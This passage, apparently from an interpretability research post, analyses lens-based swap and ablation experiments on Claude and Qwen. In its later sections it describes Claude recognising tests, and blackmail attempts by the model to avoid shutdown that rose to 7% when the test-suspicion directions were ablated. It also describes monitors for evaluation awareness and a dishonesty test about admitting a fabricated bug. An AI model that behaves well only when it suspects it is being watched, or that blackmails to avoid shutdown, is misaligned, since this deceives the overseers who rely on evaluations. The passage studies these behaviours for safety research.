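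Most failures occurred when the activation had a low cosine similarity with the original word's lens vector. This is expected from the formula, because a swap exchanges little when the original coordinate is small. A failed swap may therefore mean that the model doesn't use the concept, or that it represents the concept along a different direction from the listed word's lens vector.

To check how much the choice of direction mattered, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the intermediate in different ways, such as several descriptions of China, and subtracted the average for all intermediates. They then split each direction into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer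 as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder.

Much of the remainder's effect also seems to depend on the lens directions. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the intermediate's lens coordinates at their original values, the swap's success rate fell to 6%. For two-step facts, then, most of the effect depends on the small part of the activation that the lens can read.

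### Swapping the intermediate or the answer

A successful swap could still work through answer leakage. Comparing the layers at which intermediate and answer swaps work helps to rule this out.

Suppose a 60-layer model identifies the film by layer 30 and the director by layer 45. Swapping "Nemo" for "Jaws" from layer 50 onwards should have no effect, because the model has already identified "Andrew", but swapping "Andrew" for "Steven" should still work there. At layer 35, the film swap should work, while the director swap should do much less because there is no "Andrew" to replace yet. If the film swap worked only because it also inserted the director, the two swaps should work at the same layers.

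Gurnee and colleagues measured a 17% lead for intermediate swaps in Sonnet 4.5. If that is a share of the model's depth, it would be about ten layers in a 60-layer model. Nanda notes that in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate was also considerably more effective than swapping the answer, and he considers this good evidence that Claude computes the intermediate first. But the comparison includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it can't show that Claude worked in two steps on the other 30% of prompts.

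### Causal tests on Qwen

The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B gave a different result. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia scored each swap by how much it raised the probability of the new correct answer. They used the logit lens, the Chinese word and the answer as baselines, as they had for the readouts.

On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept at first seemed to have a weak but real effect. On closer examination, swapping the answer turned out to "strictly dominate" swapping the intermediate concept. Without the answer swap as a baseline, the result could have been reported as a modest success.

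An answer swap should work better in the late layers of any model, where only the answer still matters. Its success is a problem for the two-step account only if it also works better in earlier layers, before the model should have computed the answer. The word "strictly" suggests that the answer swap worked better wherever the two were compared.

Nanda's explanation is that the two-step facts Qwen could answer were too easy and included linearly related pairs such as France and Paris. Suppose the vector for each capital is the vector for its country plus the same "capital city" vector, d:

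v_Paris = v_France + d and v_Beijing = v_China + d

Subtracting one from the other removes d:

v_Beijing − v_Paris = v_China − v_France

A swap moves the activation along the difference between two vectors, so swapping France for China and swapping Paris for Beijing would push it in exactly the same direction, and only the distance would differ. The answer swap (Paris for Beijing) would then have the larger effect whenever "Paris" exceeded "Beijing" by more than "France" exceeded "China".

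A model with this structure might not reason in two steps. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", it could get a general sense of Frenchness from "champagne", add the idea of a capital city, and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude because of the difference between layers, but the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the Qwen prompts he examined.

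Better prompts could separate these explanations. Asking how many legs an animal has would work well because the difference between "spider" and "ant" has no obvious connection with the difference between "8" and "6". The analyst could keep only the prompts where the cosine similarity between the two differences is close to zero. If the intermediate swap is then more effective in the middle layers, the linear pairs probably caused the original result.

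To test whether the items were too easy, the analyst could remove questions that the model can answer from only part of the prompt, as Yang, Sun and colleagues did when they looked for shortcuts. If swapping the answer still works better than swapping the intermediate at every layer on the remaining questions, Qwen may not be using the intermediate, or the lens may have the wrong direction for it. Repeating the test with directions built from average activations, as was done on Claude, would help distinguish these two explanations.

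The results on Claude don't fully resolve Nanda's concern. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6", which a linear relationship can't easily explain. But in the test with 192 combinations, swaps worked best on countries, where linear relationships are most plausible, and rarely worked on animals. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this difference to how strongly each concept was present, and both explanations could be partly right.

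The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate. In the poetry experiment on Claude, the model followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" at every token position, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model must have used the planned rhyme to choose earlier words.

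Nanda finds this result on Claude convincing. Qwen may be less able to plan its rhymes, and if it doesn't plan them, there is no planned "fight" to swap. Before running the swap, an analyst could check that the model can do the task and that the intended word is readable on that prompt.

Tokenisation may be an additional problem for arithmetic. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into single digits, so an intermediate such as 22 has no token of its own. If Qwen does this, the lens has no vector for 22, and swapping a digit may not change the number in the intended way. Nanda doesn't say this caused the failure, but it would be easy to test using problems with single-digit intermediates.

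### Words for suspecting a test

Whether a listed concept affects behaviour matters more when the concept is a suspicion of being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it may not behave well in real use. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Sonnet 4.5 with the blackmail scenario, in which an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down. Early in the prompt, the Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional".

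To build a word list, they collected tokens that reached the lens's top 20 at any layer and position on six versions of the scenario, and kept those they thought clearly expressed that it was artificial. The final list had 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation" and "mock". Some are fragments with other possible meanings. "Experi" could begin "experience" as well as "experiment", and "synth" could begin "synthesis".

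The researchers chose the tokens from the same six prompts, so finding those tokens there can't confirm that the list works. This matters less for the ablation, which compares the same prompts with and without the listed directions. But another scenario might evoke different words, and the list might then miss the same suspicion.

They then ablated the 28 directions at every token and throughout the middle layers, and sampled 30 responses to each prompt. The share of responses in which Claude's reasoning explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Claude attempted blackmail in none of the 180 responses before the ablation and in 13 of 180 (7%) after it. In most of the other responses it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was at most part of the reason for its good behaviour.

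### Checking the readout against another method

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens readout to score evaluation awareness, with a much shorter word list. They took the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the average for 100 unrelated control words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the middle layers.

They compared this score with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which use a trained model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Another model judged whether each description suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested. This method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions at the starts of Claude Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts. They used all 198 and a sample of 594 others for the comparison.

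The lens score had an AUC of 0.853, so a randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85% of the time. That is good agreement for a two-word list, but the score would still produce many false alarms because flagged positions are so rare. At this AUC, a cut-off that catches 80% of the flagged positions might also catch about 25% of the others. Across the full set, that would be about 158 flagged positions and more than 23,000 unflagged ones.

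Three further checks gave mostly favourable results. On all six sets of evaluations tested, the score rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating a conversation as a test and fell when they steered it the other way. When they rewrote the prompts in 11 sets to look more like real use, the score fell on all of them, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. But of 16 evaluations, only 12 scored higher than real coding sessions and only ten scored higher than ordinary conversations. A low score therefore doesn't mean a transcript came from real use. A high score can also be a false alarm, since "fictional" may rank highly when someone is discussing a novel.

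The NLAs could also be wrong. Nanda is not fully convinced that they detect evaluation awareness, and he points out that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embeddings, so they may agree for the wrong reason. He would still become moderately more confident that a model suspected a test if the lens showed this suspicion during an evaluation and the model hadn't mentioned it.

### Whether removal only stops the model from saying the words

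Nanda is more sceptical of the ablation. A lens vector represents a tendency to say a word, so removing the vector for "fake" may only stop the model from writing "fake". A model that writes that the scenario is a test will probably act on that statement, so preventing it from writing this could change its reasoning and its decision, even if it recognises the test just as clearly. Nanda suspects that deleting the listed words from the output vocabulary would also greatly reduce how often the model mentions a test.

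The list provides slight evidence against the simplest version of this objection. It includes "testing" but not "test", and in one of the published responses without ablation, the model calls the scenario "clearly a test of my ethics". The ablation nearly eliminated such statements even though it didn't directly remove the word "test". But the two words' lens vectors probably overlap, so removing one would partly suppress the other.

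Nanda expects that some of the effect is real, because before the ablation Claude didn't attempt blackmail even in the 52 or so of the 180 responses that didn't mention a test. If failing to mention a test were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 responses would be 0.93^52, or about 2%. This calculation treats the responses as independent, although they came from only six prompts. The responses that didn't mention a test may also have differed in other ways.

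The control that would answer the objection is to ban the words from the output without changing the activations. The ban should include "test" and other obvious ways of saying the same thing, or the model could express its suspicion in different words. The reverse control is to remove the concept from the activations but still let the model say the words. The table shows the approximate blackmail rates that each explanation predicts in its simplest form:

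| Condition | If recognising the test matters | If only saying it matters |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 0% |
| Words banned, activations unchanged | 0% | 7% |
| Directions ablated, words still possible | 7% | 0% |
| Directions ablated everywhere | 7% | 7% |

The ablation on Claude compared only the top and bottom rows, where the predictions are the same. A result between 0% and 7% in either middle row would suggest that both recognition and verbal statements matter.

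Banning a word is simple, but ablating its direction while leaving the word available is harder. One possible method comes from a different experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words already among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They made this exception so that the ablation would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of the next word. The same exception would let Claude write "fake" when it was about to, but remove the direction elsewhere.

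Another option is to ablate only the earlier part of the middle layers. In a separate test, the researchers described a country without naming it and asked Claude to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the country's direction in the later layers made Claude less likely to say its name under both instructions. Ablating it in the earlier layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the country when asked, but made Claude about five times as likely to name it when told to name a different one. Lens directions can therefore affect how a model uses a concept without controlling whether it can say the word. In the blackmail scenario, an early-layer ablation might leave Claude able to call the scenario a test, which would make any increase in blackmail harder to attribute to Claude being unable to say the words.

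The analyst also needs to check that the effect doesn't come from general damage to the model. In the country test, a change of the same size along another country's direction caused significantly fewer mistakes. The equivalent check for the blackmail scenario would be to ablate 28 unrelated words that remove as much of the activation as the listed words do.

A model that doesn't depend on the listed concept can serve as a further control. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked, which also made it more honest when nobody asked it to reflect. They then ablated 176 words related to ethics and reflection. On a test of whether the model would admit to fabricating a software bug, the trained model's dishonesty score rose from 0.07 to 0.22 while the original model's stayed at 0.25, so the ablation didn't make models more dishonest in general. On a second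 test, about deceptive instructions, they ablated 63 such words. The trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the original model's also rose by 0.10, so more than half of the trained model's increase could have come from an effect unrelated to the training.
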